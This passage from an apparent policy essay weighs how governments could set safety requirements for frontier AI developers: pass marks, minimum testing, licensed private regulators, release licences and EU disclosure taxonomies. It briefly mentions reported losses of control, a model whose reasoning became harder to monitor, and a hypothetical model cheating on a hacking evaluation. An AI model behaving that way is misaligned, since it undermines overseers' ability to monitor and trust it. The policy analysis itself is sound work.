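A pass mark does have one advantage over the other three requirements, because it is meant to measure whether the model is safe. A company could report every incident on time, keep perfect records and complete its shutdown drill, then release a model that should not have been released. The fixed requirements mostly make it easier to discover and respond to bad decisions, but they don't establish how much risk is acceptable.

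In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose different criteria for policies on automated AI research. These include that a policy should impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and that it shouldn't put careful developers at a disadvantage. These criteria assess whether a policy is worth having, while the test above assesses whether a fixed rule would work. A legislature should want a requirement to pass both. Record-keeping probably does. Compliance with a cap on automated research is hard to observe, and the cap could be a heavy burden if the danger turned out to be small, so the case for it depends much more on how likely one thinks the danger is.

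### Who should set the requirements

The best argument for letting developers keep choosing their own methods is that they have much of the relevant technical expertise and that a rule written too early could entrench an ineffective policy, as Scott Singer and twelve co-authors argue in *Trust but Verify*. The main reply is that companies with this expertise also have products to sell and so, in Becerra's words, "do not get to grade their own safety". This reply supports outside checks more than it supports telling developers how to test. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California build on SB 53 by strengthening evaluation and ensuring that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, where he welcomed the state's report for advancing the discussion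 of independent evaluation.

The case for a **government minimum** is strongest when developers are racing. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly for fear of falling behind careless rivals, and a minimum that binds everyone puts careful developers at less of a disadvantage. A minimum is also popular in California, where roughly three in four people in a spring 2026 Carnegie survey said the government should require testing of advanced models. Critics reply that companies may treat the minimum as a target. If the law required 200 hours of testing, the hypothetical company's finance team might ask why it was paying for 500. That risk is real, but a company under competitive pressure may cut its testing anyway, and without a minimum it could cut it to zero.

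Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in **licensed private regulators**. The government would set goals and license private organisations to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed organisation. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Such a market could bring in money and specialists faster than a public agency can, which matters when the federal testing centre has so little money. California's plan borrows much of this design, and Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on it.

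Regulators could compete for developers by being lenient. If four regulators shared twelve developers equally, a regulator would lose a third of its business if one developer left. The government is supposed to prevent this leniency by threatening to revoke the licences of regulators that miss public goals. But a goal such as "no catastrophe" provides hardly any data on which regulators are meeting it. Having the state assign regulators to developers would be a better defence. Regulators could then compete for the state's approval, for example by finding flaws that others had missed. But developers could no longer choose their regulator, which would remove some of the pressure to keep costs down.

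Others think a developer should need a **licence** to release a frontier model. They can point out that penalties and emergency orders apply only after a company has made a bad decision, and that nobody can recall published weights. The main objection is that officials don't yet have agreed criteria for deciding which models are safe enough, so they might delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones because the paperwork looks complete. A narrower licence could avoid part of this problem if it depended at first on things officials can check, such as whether evaluators had enough time and whether the shutdown worked. It would still let a dangerous model through if its developer had followed every procedure.

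The Trump administration takes nearly the opposite view. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's strategy of removing regulation it considers burdensome so that the United States can win the AI race, particularly against China. The best argument for this position is that the harms of regulation are more certain than the benefits. Delays hold back useful products as well as dangerous ones, and a mistaken federal rule affects the whole country and can be difficult to repeal. Fist and colleagues support some preparation for automated AI research but warn against creating a regulator likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

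Some requirements would hardly slow developers down. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 losses of control. If each took 20 hours to report, 80 would take one person about 40 weeks, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A federal deadline could reduce the burden, since developers otherwise have to follow different state rules. A cap on automated research, by contrast, is meant to slow development, so its supporters have to argue that the danger justifies the delay.

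### Making developers disclose their choices

A government can take a middle course between fixing a requirement and leaving it open by making every developer explain the same decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points where developers have to make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Each developer would place its decisions in the taxonomy and state the principles behind them, but would still be free to decide as it liked.

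The proposal responds to a gap in the EU's Code, which asks companies to justify some of their choices but lets them decide how much explanation is enough. Other choices can look like technical details. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biological weapons, it counted refusals as correct answers. That was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But the choice is partly a judgement about whether it is worse to overrate a model or underrate it, and nothing requires a company to say so.

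Martino Lena gives two more examples. OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. With better measurements, OpenAI might know how much monitoring it had lost, but it would still have to decide how much loss to accept. Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then within days committed to embedded evaluators. Both decisions may have been defensible. Under the taxonomy, the AI Office could compare them with other companies' decisions and question a developer whose decisions consistently differed from the rest.

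A duty to disclose choices would suit the many questions that have no agreed answer yet, and it meets the test for fixed requirements fairly well. For example, every developer has to decide how to score refusals, and an outsider can see whether it answered that question. An outdated question does less harm than an outdated pass mark, though the list would still need revision as new kinds of choices appeared.

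The main weakness is that companies could give empty answers, such as writing that they "balanced safety and usefulness" under every heading. The AI Office could make this harder by asking what the result would have been under the main alternative to the company's choice. The hypothetical company, for example, would have to report its hacking score with cheating counted as success. If the score rose from three tasks to five, it would cross the company's own threshold of four, and officials would know to question the decision not to count cheating.

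Disclosure also can't stop a developer from openly making a bad choice. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast, and may be right about pass marks. The objection is weaker against deadlines and record-keeping, which don't depend on knowing what a safe model looks like. California could require those now and use the taxonomy for choices it can't yet judge, such as how to score refusals. If most developers come to make one of those choices the same way for good reasons, the state could consider requiring it.
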